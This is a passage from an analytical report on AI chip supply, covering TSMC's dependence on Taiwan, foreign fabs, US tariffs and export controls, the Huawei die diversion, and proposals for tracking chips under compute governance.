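Replacing losses from a stock of 39 million H100-equivalents would take 1.2 million a year at a 3% loss rate and 3.5 million at 9%. Huawei is the largest producer that does not need TSMC for new dies. Epoch AI estimates that it sold about 132,000 H100-equivalents in the fourth quarter of 2025, or half a million a year at that pace. Some of those chips used dies it had stockpiled from TSMC. Even if Huawei doubled its output, China could not quickly overtake the rest of the world during a halt.

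### Who would hold the remaining chips

Companies that already owned accelerators would gain from a halt relative to those that planned to buy them. Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of total computing power, and Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest. Google and Amazon use or rent out most of their own accelerators, and the other big cloud companies own many of Nvidia's. A young company with money but no chips would have to rent from these companies.

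The leading AI developers could still expand for some time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to other users. If the leading developers use 40% of it, they could grow 2.5-fold by taking over the rest. If their use tripled each year, they would reach that limit after about ten months. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so they would probably outbid many smaller users.

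A halt would therefore hit small users first and the largest training runs later. Better software would keep making existing chips more useful. Epoch AI finds that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. But some of that extra gain probably came from newer chips with faster memory, and that part would end with the halt.

### What TSMC is building abroad

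TSMC has pledged $265 billion for Arizona, up from $12 billion in 2020. US grants, customers' wishes and the threat of tariffs all encouraged the increase. The latest $100 billion, added in July 2026, will pay for what Wei described as "probably additional four or more fabs", including packaging plants. He gave no schedule and said it would depend on the market. The pledge is a statement of intent, and TSMC can spread the spending over many years.

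TSMC's partners in Kumamoto include Sony, Denso and Toyota. The Japanese government has promised up to ¥1.2 trillion in subsidies for two fabs there, including the one that will make N3 wafers.

TSMC may build in Texas next. According to 张, Wei said in October that TSMC had sent a team there to evaluate sites, separately from its talks about Terafab. Fabs take too long to build for a site still under evaluation to add N3 wafers by 2028.

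TSMC is expanding faster in Taiwan than abroad, so its production there can grow even as it builds more fabs in other countries. It plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad. Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a summary and transcript of the January earnings call, notes that a significant share of 2-nanometer capacity will be in the United States but that Taiwan will remain the main base.

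### The price of insurance

Fabs abroad lower TSMC's gross margin. In October the company expected them to reduce it by close to 2 percentage points in 2026, and by 3 to 4 points in the next several years as more American fabs start up. This dilution is roughly:

dilution = share of revenue from fabs abroad × difference in margin

If fabs abroad brought in 10% of revenue at a margin 30 points lower, they would dilute the overall margin by 3 points. A wafer that sells for $20,000 would cost $6,400 to make in Taiwan at a 68% margin, and $12,400 abroad at a 38% margin. These numbers are only illustrative, and part of the real dilution comes from fabs that already employ staff but sell nothing yet.

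Construction and labor cost more in the United States, and a small site spreads its fixed costs over fewer wafers. TSMC expects Arizona's costs to fall as the site grows. Customers pay some of the difference. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona would cost between 5% and 20% more than those from Taiwan.

On TSMC's expected 2026 revenue of $176 billion, a dilution of 3 to 4 points is $5.3–7.0 billion a year. We can treat that as an insurance premium against a halt. Suppose fabs abroad kept 10% of output going and prevented a tenth of the losses in Haines's estimate, or $60–100 billion a year. A premium of $6 billion a year would pay for itself if the annual chance were 6–10% for a one-year halt, or 2–3% for a three-year halt.

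The calculation probably understates the benefit, since the remaining wafers would go to the most valuable uses. But TSMC and its customers pay the premium while most of the benefit goes to the wider economy, which is a reasonable argument for subsidies.

### What fabs abroad still need from Taiwan

Arizona's first fab already makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell on the N5 family of processes. If all of its 20,000 wafers per month went to accelerators of that size, at 14 to 25 per wafer, it could supply 3.4 to 6.0 million accelerators a year. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, that would be 8.5 to 15 million H100-equivalents, compared with the roughly 24 million the world added in 2026. On paper, this one fab could replace a third or more of that growth during a halt in Taiwan.

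Fabs abroad do not yet end the dependence on Taiwan, because wafers from Arizona have had to go there for CoWoS packaging. The outside packagers ASE and SPIL also do much of their work in Taiwan. In January 2026, TSMC was still applying for permits for its first packaging plant in Arizona, and Amkor's plant nearby is not due to start production until about 2028. Until these plants open, a packaging line abroad would probably protect supply more per dollar than another fab would.

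Memory supply also depends partly on Taiwan. SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, buys the base dies for its HBM4 stacks from TSMC, while Samsung makes its own.

Dependence on people and research is harder to measure. TSMC develops its processes in Hsinchu and starts each new node in Taiwan, near its research teams. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that about half of TSMC's 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan. A running fab could probably continue for months without help from headquarters if it had spare parts and photomasks, but it would struggle to start a new node or raise yields on a new product.

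Taiwanese policy reinforces this pattern, as the government reviews TSMC's large foreign investments and wants the newest processes to stay at home. In late 2025, officials described an "N-2" rule that requires processes abroad to be two generations behind the best one in Taiwan. Its effect on N3 depends on how officials count generations. If A16, an improved version of N2 with power delivered through the back of the wafer, counts as its own generation, N3 is two behind once A16 enters production. If A16 belongs to the N2 family, as TSMC describes it, a strict reading would not allow N3 abroad until A14 arrives in 2028. Arizona's N3 fab opens before that, and TSMC has kept its schedule, so the rule does not seem to be an obstacle for N3, though it matters more for later nodes.

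The protection a foreign fab gives depends on the hazard. An earthquake in Tainan would not affect fabs in Arizona or Kumamoto, and TSMC's Taiwanese staff could still help both. Kumamoto also has earthquakes, but severe ones are very unlikely to hit Tainan and Kumamoto at the same time. In a blockade of Taiwan, the foreign fabs would have to operate without packaging and engineers from the island. In a war, they could also lose TSMC's research, and southern Japan, which hosts military bases, might come under attack.

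### N3 output outside Taiwan by 2028

Apart from test production, TSMC makes no N3 wafers abroad yet. SETN's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (2026) confirms start dates of the third quarter of 2027 for Arizona and 2028 for Kumamoto. The share of N3 output these fabs can reach by the end of 2028 depends on their size, how long they take to reach full production, and how much N3 output grows in Taiwan.

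| N3 wafers per month, end of 2028 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 12,500 | 23,000 | 30,000 |
| Kumamoto | 0 | 8,000 | 30,000 |
| Taiwan | 270,000 | 247,500 | 220,000 |
| Share outside Taiwan | 4% | 11% | 21% |

The middle case assumes that every new fab can process 25,000 wafers per month and ramps up evenly over 18 months, and that Kumamoto starts in mid-2028. For Taiwan, it takes the suppliers' figure of 210,000 wafers per month for mid-2027 and adds the full capacity of the first new Tainan fab and half that of the second.

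In the low case, foreign fabs each have a capacity of 20,000 wafers per month and take two years to ramp up, and Kumamoto starts only at the end of the year. This case also assumes that both Tainan fabs are larger and already running at full capacity. In the high case, foreign fabs each have a capacity of 30,000 wafers per month and reach it within a year, and the figure of 210,000 includes the first Tainan fab.

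The best single estimate is therefore about a tenth. The average over all of 2028 is only about 7% in the middle case, because both foreign fabs would still be ramping up. TSMC could raise the foreign share without building anything abroad by converting N3 lines in Taiwan to N2, but it has little reason to do so while N3 is scarce.

In the middle case, fabs abroad would make 31,000 N3 wafers a month, a tenth of the total. That would be enough for 430,000 to 780,000 Rubin GPUs a month if all the wafers went to AI and enough packaging and memory were available. Under those conditions, a halt in Taiwan at the end of 2028 would sharply slow the growth of AI computing but not end it.

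### Tariffs and trade terms

The United States has used tariffs to push chip production out of Taiwan. In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that half of the chips America needs be made in the United States. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, rejected a 50-50 split. The two governments settled on investment targets and tariff relief instead.

The United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum on January 15, 2026. Taiwanese companies promised $250 billion of direct investment in the United States, and Taiwan promised credit guarantees for up to $250 billion more, according to NTD's *US Cuts Tariffs on Select Taiwan Goods, but Chip Question Remains Open*. It is unclear how much of TSMC's $265 billion counts toward the companies' $250 billion, so the two figures should not be added together. USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* confirms that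 Taiwan receives preferential treatment in return in the chip investigation under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs for national security reasons.

According to *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade, Investment* (Diamond, 2026), a Taiwanese company building chip capacity in the United States can import 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. After it finishes building, it can import 1.5 times the new capacity duty-free. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, adds that companies pay a reduced rate on imports above the first quota.

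Suppose TSMC is building American capacity for 50,000 wafers per month. During construction, it can import the output of 125,000 wafers per month duty-free. Afterward it can import 75,000 and make 50,000 locally, so the duty-free supply is still 125,000, but 40% of it comes from American fabs. TSMC has to build more American capacity to sell more without paying duty.

A broader trade agreement followed the memorandum on February 12, capping US duties on Taiwanese goods at 15%, down from 20%. The agreement needs the approval of Taiwan's legislature, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026), and NTD described it as still pending in May.

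Eight days after the signing, the US Supreme Court struck down the "reciprocal" tariffs that the agreement was meant to reduce. The ruling did not affect Section 232. According to Taiwan Today, Cheng said products open to Section 232 investigations made up 76% of the value of Taiwan's exports to the United States in 2024, so most of the trade depends on the chip terms rather than the general rate.

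The legal basis for the general rate has changed twice since then. TechNews' *美公布 301 調查結果，台灣適用稅率 10%* (2026) describes a temporary worldwide tariff of 10% that expired on July 24. A new 10% duty on certain Taiwanese goods took effect the same day under Section 301, which covers unfair trade practices, in this case the alleged failure of 60 economies to keep out products of forced labor. According to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026), Cheng said the rate was not final because the United States was also investigating excess manufacturing capacity. SETN reports that in late November, US officials proposed a 15% rate for Taiwan in that second case. The proposed rate, which is also not final, is the lowest tier and would include ordinary duties rather than be added to them.

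For accelerators, the chip tariff matters much more. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) describes a 25% tariff with an exemption for US data centers. A review that could end the exemption was due on July 1, but the government had not published it by late August. Epoch AI puts the price of an Nvidia B300 at $43,000, so without the exemption the tariff could add up to $10,750 to each. By comparison, the reported 15% increase in N3 wafer prices would add at most $215 to a Rubin GPU.

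Lutnick said on September 2 that a broad chip tariff was coming and that companies committed to American manufacturing would be exempt, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. He also expected Taiwan to announce another $20–30 billion of investment, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026). TSMC's plans in Arizona should qualify it for most of the relief. The tariffs can influence where the company builds its next fabs, but they cannot speed up delivery of the N3 wafers that customers are waiting for now.

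## The foundry as a point of control over AI chips

Concentrated chip production makes the supply of accelerators fragile, and it also gives governments a way to control who gets them. The United States already uses this control to keep advanced chips from China. Some researchers also want to use it to enforce international limits on AI development. They call this approach compute governance, which means overseeing AI through the chips and data centers it needs.

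### Why production is the easiest place to count chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes why computing power is easier to regulate than algorithms or data. Large training runs use a lot of electricity in large buildings, so outsiders can detect them. Chips are physical goods, so a government can keep them from a buyer. The number of operations also gives a rough measure of what a developer can do.

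Counts of AI chips are most reliable before the chips leave the factory. Fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide made logic chips below 14 nanometers in 2023, according to Ansari, and TSMC makes nearly all accelerators in a few of them. After the sale, the chips spread to thousands of buildings. An inspector at the fab knows how many chips were made, which an inspector cannot learn by visiting data centers.

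Akimitsu cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who describe how a state that controls such a central point can deny others access and learn from what passes through. Export controls mainly deny access, while proposals to track production depend on learning what passes through.

### US rules on chips, machines and memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the US export rules. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require a license for a foreign-made product if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or tools. The rules apply to TSMC's fabs in Taiwan because the fabs contain American equipment, and no company can make leading-edge chips without American technology, software or tools.

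Since October 2022, exporters have needed a license to send chips above a performance limit to China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the limit a year later, after finding that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI as the controlled ones. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

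In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its rule on exporting older accelerators to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. Blackwell and Rubin exceed both limits. An exporter may ship China at most half as many units as it ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment. The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the country first.

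The exporter must also certify that production for China will not divert foundry capacity from similar or more advanced chips for American users. The H200 is made on TSMC's N5 family of processes. TSMC is short of capacity on both N5 and N3 and converts lines from one to the other, so the capacity used for almost any new H200 wafer could have made chips for American customers. The condition is much easier to meet with chips that Nvidia already has in stock. How strict it is in practice depends on the evidence BIS accepts.

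The 2022 rule also covered chipmaking machines. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to more types of machine and to HBM. The most important machines come from ASML, and the Dutch government has never licensed the export of an EUV machine to China. The HBM controls add to Huawei's shortage of memory.

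BIS decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips abroad that it could not buy. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, an exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s (12,000,000 / 15,800). BIS (2026) describes the rule as a way to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

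The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The firm thinks some of the government's claims about older data center deals could be challenged. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, so BIS may still change parts of the rule.

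| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips to China | In force; case-by-case review for the H200 and similar or slower chips |
| Chipmaking machines and HBM | In force |
| Foundry checks on customers | In force since January 2025; stricter since November 19, 2026 |
| Licenses for five more countries | In force since November 19, 2026 |
| Data centers serving Chinese companies | In force since November 19, 2026; existing services have until February 17, 2027, to get a license |
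| AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 | Mostly repealed on November 19, 2026; BIS had not enforced it |
| Affiliates rule, which extends controls to companies owned by blacklisted ones | Suspended until at least November 9, 2026; unclear since |

On the affiliates rule, BIS (2025) announced that the suspension would end on that date unless it issued an extension.

### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

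Until 2025, foundries relied heavily on what customers told them about a chip's performance. In October 2023, BIS gave them a list of warning signs, such as a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. A foundry that noticed a warning sign had to investigate before shipping.

In October 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die that TSMC had made. Huawei had been on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, since 2019, and TSMC said it had not supplied the company since September 2020. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. In January 2025, BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List.

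The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated the number of dies at 2 million. Making that many would have taken 30,000 to 51,000 wafers, assuming about 79 dies per wafer and a yield of 50–85%. That is 1–1.5% of the wafers TSMC ships in a quarter, so the orders would not have stood out by their size.

TSMC presumably knew exactly how many wafers it had made, but it did not know who would use them. This is a serious problem for any system that relies on the foundry, because an accurate count is of little use if it is recorded under the wrong customer. Once TechInsights had found the die, it was easy to trace because few manufacturers could have made it. By then, however, Huawei had the chips, and nobody could recall them.

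Foundries also have less reason to question customers when business is slow. TSMC's 7-nanometer lines, which made the Huawei dies, were short of orders in 2023, though there is no public evidence that this affected its checks. In 2026 TSMC could turn away a doubtful N3 customer without losing revenue, because others would immediately take the wafers, but that may not be true in the next downturn. Penalties can offset the weaker incentive to check customers. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more over the Huawei dies.

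### Stricter checks since 2025

BIS concluded that the warning signs had not been enough. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a foundry often cannot judge a chip's final performance, because the design is confidential or another company does the packaging. The rule therefore relies on the process node and the number of transistors, which are easier to verify.

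A foundry must now assume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometer or newer process is a controlled AI chip that needs a license. It can ship the chip without a license only if a trusted party vouches for the chip.

| Who vouches | What is required | Change in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The designer | "Approved" status from BIS, or temporary "authorized" status | None |
| The foundry | It packages the chip itself and confirms a low transistor count | No longer enough for designers from certain countries |
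| An approved packager | It confirms a low transistor count | No longer enough for designers from certain countries |

WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) summarizes the original options. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) gives the normal limit as 30 billion transistors. It adds that the restriction on foundries and packagers now applies to designers with a location or ultimate parent in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or in the five countries newly covered by the license rule.

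BIS initially approved 33 chip designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom and Meta, and 24 packagers. Other designers based in Taiwan or certain allied countries count as authorized for now, unless their ultimate parent company is in China or another embargoed country. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved their deadline to apply for approval from April 2026 to December 31, 2026. After that date, authorized status lasts only 180 days from the application.

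The foundry sends BIS a quarterly report on each authorized designer, listing the types and quantities of advanced chips sold, along with a questionnaire about whether the company is genuine and whether anything about its orders is suspicious. Approved designers are exempt, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, which design most of the world's accelerators. The reports therefore cover the customers BIS knows least about but don't give it a count of all AI chips.

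The current rule would probably have stopped the Sophgo orders, because TSMC would have needed a license. A designer headquartered in China cannot become approved or authorized, and since November TSMC has been unable to clear such a designer's chips by counting transistors. The rule still depends on the foundry and BIS knowing who owns a customer and where its chips will go.

The stricter checks also burden honest companies. Small designers in Singapore or Malaysia now need BIS approval or a license before a foundry can deliver their advanced chips, even if the chips have nothing to do with AI. 이 reports that Samsung's foundry and South Korean packagers, six of which are on the approved list, may lose business as a result.

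### Proposals to track every new chip

Export controls are meant to keep chips from certain buyers. The parties to an international agreement to limit AI development would need to know where all the chips are, including those in the United States.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines what governments would need if they decided to restrain AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In the proposed system, states would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, and make sure new chips went only there. Running existing models would remain legal.

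*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight earlier proposals and splits the task into monitoring known chips, keeping new chips from escaping, and finding hidden ones. Ansari rates 20 technical measures by how close they are to being usable.

| | Barnett | Koopmanschap and Barten | Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the fab | Governments track production closely | Tracking of each accelerator begins; fabs that cannot be tracked must stop | Each chip gets a unique identifier in a registry |
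| At packaging | No separate step | Tracking continues through testing and packaging | Covered by the same supply chain record |
| At installation | Chips go only to monitored data centers and report their location | Chips go into facilities with inspectors, cameras and power measurements | The registry records where chips are used and when they are destroyed |
| Who inspects | Each state at home, with international verification | Inspectors, but the institution is left open | A national regulator or a treaty body, depending on the agreement |
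| Main assumptions | Major powers cooperate, and production stays concentrated | Production stays concentrated; law, cost and mutual distrust are left aside | Production stays concentrated long enough to develop the missing technology |

None of the three proposals is a working procedure for a fab. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is much easier than finding those already sold, but does not describe what an inspector at TSMC would do each day. Koopmanschap and Barten believe tracking is already technically feasible and governments could halt production if tracking failed. They do not work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is likely to be the hardest part.

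Ansari rates physical inspections as usable today and a chip registry as achievable in the near term. Measures inside the chip, such as a tamper-proof counter of its operations, would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread. If work began now, they would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Tracking at the fab could start much earlier because it does not depend on these on-chip measures.

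### How exact would the count have to be?

Counting wafers is not enough to establish how many working dies a fab makes, because yield varies. Suppose about 117,000 wafers a month, or 60% of N3 output, were used for Rubin dies, with 61 on each wafer. An error of one percentage point in the assumed yield would change the estimate by about 71,000 dies a month, enough for 34,000 GPUs after packaging losses. Inspectors would need the test result for every die and proof that the fab had destroyed those that failed. TSMC already tests its dies, so the main difficulty would be getting access to the data and checking that it was genuine.

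Memory deliveries could provide a second count of finished packages. A Rubin GPU has eight HBM stacks. If TSMC reported a million finished Rubin packages but memory makers had delivered 8.8 million stacks for Rubin, there would be enough memory for another 100,000 packages. Some of those stacks would be in storage or lost in failed packages, but inspectors would know how large a gap to explain. Falsifying both counts would require cooperation between companies in different countries.

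A trusted server could help verify an installed chip's location by sending it a coded request and timing the reply. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The H100 already has the secure hardware that the method requires. The method only works for chips that reply, so inspectors would have to investigate every chip that stopped replying.

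### Chips already sold

Tracking chips at the fab does not cover those already made. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data, 15.7 million have a known owner, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to a mix of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would still be unaccounted for after further research. Knowing a chip's owner is also not enough to locate it. Epoch AI has linked 15% of the chips to a particular data center, though it looked only for large data centers.

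Smaller groups of hidden chips are harder to find. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and satellites can usually spot its cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 looks like a hospital's or hotel's, and 100 fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10,000 figure on a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may do better. If the owner is actively hiding the site, even 100,000 chips might go unnoticed, though Koopmanschap and Barten consider hiding that many difficult.

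If computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips sold before tracking began would make up 38% of the total after one year and 15% after two. But a ban depends on whether enough untracked chips exist for a dangerous training run, and their number would fall only slowly as they wore out. At the current growth rate, starting to track chips a year later would leave 2.6 times as much computing power untracked.

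### Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed

The most serious technical objection is that a limit on computing power weakens as algorithms improve. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a limit of between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, governments have to lower the limit, and small unmonitored groups of chips eventually become large enough to train such models. Barnett warns that governing AI through chips would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough.

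Even a fairly small hidden data center is a concern. An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Ten thousand of them, around the limit of what satellites reliably detect, would take 289 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, while Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times.

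| Efficiency gain per year | Training time now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 289 days | 96 days | 32 days |
| 6× | 289 days | 48 days | 8 days |
| 60× | 289 days | 5 days | 2 hours |

The table assumes that the owners of the hidden chips know the best methods, which they might not. It also covers only the final training run. Developers use large numbers of chips for experiments, so a shortage can slow the search for better algorithms, even if each finished model needs fewer chips. Because new methods would still erode the limit, Barnett wants restrictions on some AI research as well as on chips.

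Better algorithms do less damage to export controls, because these aim to keep one country ahead rather than to enforce a fixed limit. If the United States has R times as much computing power as China, and both use algorithms that improve by a factor of g each year, China can train today's American models after

delay in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

If the United States has ten times China's computing power and the yearly gain is sixfold, China would reach a given capability about 15 months later. The delay would be about 25 months with a threefold gain and 7 months with a sixtyfold one. The United States would keep its tenfold lead, but the controls could not keep any particular capability out of China for long.

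### Do controls speed up China's own production?

A company that cannot buy foreign chips has a strong reason to buy domestic ones, and its orders pay for better fabs. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation, while very loose ones let too many chips through. A model like this can show that controls could backfire, but not how large the effect would be.

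China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls. The government set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year. The controls probably had the most effect on private Chinese companies, which had preferred Nvidia and TSMC. Researchers disagree about how far China has come. Ansari contrasts one assessment that its chip manufacturing is generations behind with another that its newest chips are approaching recent Western designs. Both may be right, since a good design can partly compensate for an older process.

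Controls on EUV machines make it harder for Chinese fabs to produce advanced chips, whatever the demand, but controls on foreign accelerators give Huawei more customers. A government that mainly wanted to hold back China's chip industry might therefore block the machines and allow chip sales, which is close to the policy the United States adopted for the H200 in January.

The drawback of that policy is that it gives China more computing power now. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could ship up to 500,000 to China. That would equal about a year of Huawei's output at its pace in late 2025. If the aim is to limit China's AI over the next two years, selling the chips is counterproductive. It makes more sense if the aim is to keep China dependent into the 2030s, but only if Chinese buyers respond by ordering less from Huawei. Because both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips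 are scarce, they may buy all they can get of both.

### Who would hold the power

Any foundry-based system gives a lot of power to the governments that control it. Ansari considers this the main obstacle to letting an authority switch chips off remotely, because countries that import chips would see this power as a threat to their sovereignty. A corrupt or oppressive government could misuse a chip registry, and established AI companies could lobby for rules that shut out smaller rivals. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the usual model for such proposals, inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states and cannot turn off a reactor.

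The January 2026 rule gives other countries a reason to worry because it protects supply for American customers but not for buyers in Japan, Europe or Taiwan. Export controls that began as security policy now also influence who is served first in a shortage. Washington is also negotiating with Taiwan over tariffs and investment, so other governments may doubt that it would run a tracking system neutrally.

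TSMC would also have the awkward role of checking the customers who pay it. Its records would show how many accelerators each AI company was about to receive, information that would be valuable to competitors and intelligence agencies. Concentration also adds a security risk. Ansari warns that a state could insert a hidden weakness during design, manufacturing or packaging, and a single success could affect an entire production run.

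Some proposals would spread the authority, for example by requiring a majority of a group of governments to approve certain training runs. Ansari notes that nobody has designed such a system in detail. A registry would be less threatening than a remote switch because it gives its operator information but no direct control over the chips. It could also be run jointly from the start. Taiwan would have to be closely involved in either system, and it has shown some willingness to act on its own, adding Huawei and SMIC to its export control list in June 2025.

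### Can more fabs and easier oversight go together?

Supply security and oversight seem to require opposite policies. The industry needs fabs in more countries to survive an earthquake or a blockade. But Barnett calls the concentrated supply chain "a governance asset that should be actively preserved" and wants export controls on chipmaking machines to prevent more states from building fabs. At a minimum, Barnett wants the machines to go only to countries likely to accept inspections later, a condition that new fabs in Arizona and Japan could meet.

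The number of sites to monitor is a minor problem. The IAEA oversees more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, while TSMC plans to add only four N3 fabs to a short list by the end of 2028. The new fabs' operators and locations matter more.

| New capacity | Effect on supply | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC fab in a cooperating country | Protects against a local disaster in Taiwan | One more site, with the same owner and records |
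| Samsung, Intel or Rapidus fab in a cooperating country | Also protects against a failure at TSMC | Another company to inspect, with different records |
| Fab in a country that refuses inspections | Mainly protects that country | Output that nobody else can verify |

A system for tracking AI chips has to include packaging. Wafers from Arizona now go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging, so an inspector could count nearly all of TSMC's accelerators there. New packaging plants in Arizona would make supply safer, but some chips would then never pass through Taiwan, so the system would need to cover those plants from their first day.

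Even cooperating states would find it hard to protect supply while keeping the ability to stop it, because supply that survives a blockade also survives an attempt by other governments to stop it. Today, a halt in Taiwan would end most of the world's production. If Arizona makes 23,000 N3 wafers a month by the end of 2028, it could supply 320,000 to 575,000 Rubin GPUs a month, provided there was enough memory and packaging. The United States could then leave an agreement and keep producing. It would still need HBM from South Korea and machines, parts and service from ASML, so other countries would keep some influence, but that influence would take effect much more slowly than a halt in wafer deliveries.

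Concentration in Taiwan also does little to bring China into an agreement. SMIC does not depend on TSMC, so counting SMIC's chips would require China's consent no matter how few fabs there are elsewhere. In return, China would presumably demand the same access to fabs in Taiwan and Arizona. The arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which Barnett cites, are a precedent for such inspections, but the owner of a leading-edge fab would also be very reluctant to reveal trade secrets to a competitor's government.

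Keeping chip production in Taiwan to preserve oversight would be risky. If a war destroyed the fabs there, every large country would rush to build its own, and few would wait to agree on inspections. Governments would probably have more oversight if production spread gradually and countries had to agree to inspections before receiving EUV lithography machines. Only ASML makes these machines, so this requirement could be enforced for now. Once the machines were delivered, the host country would have much less reason to agree. TSMC is already equipping its second Arizona fab without such a requirement.
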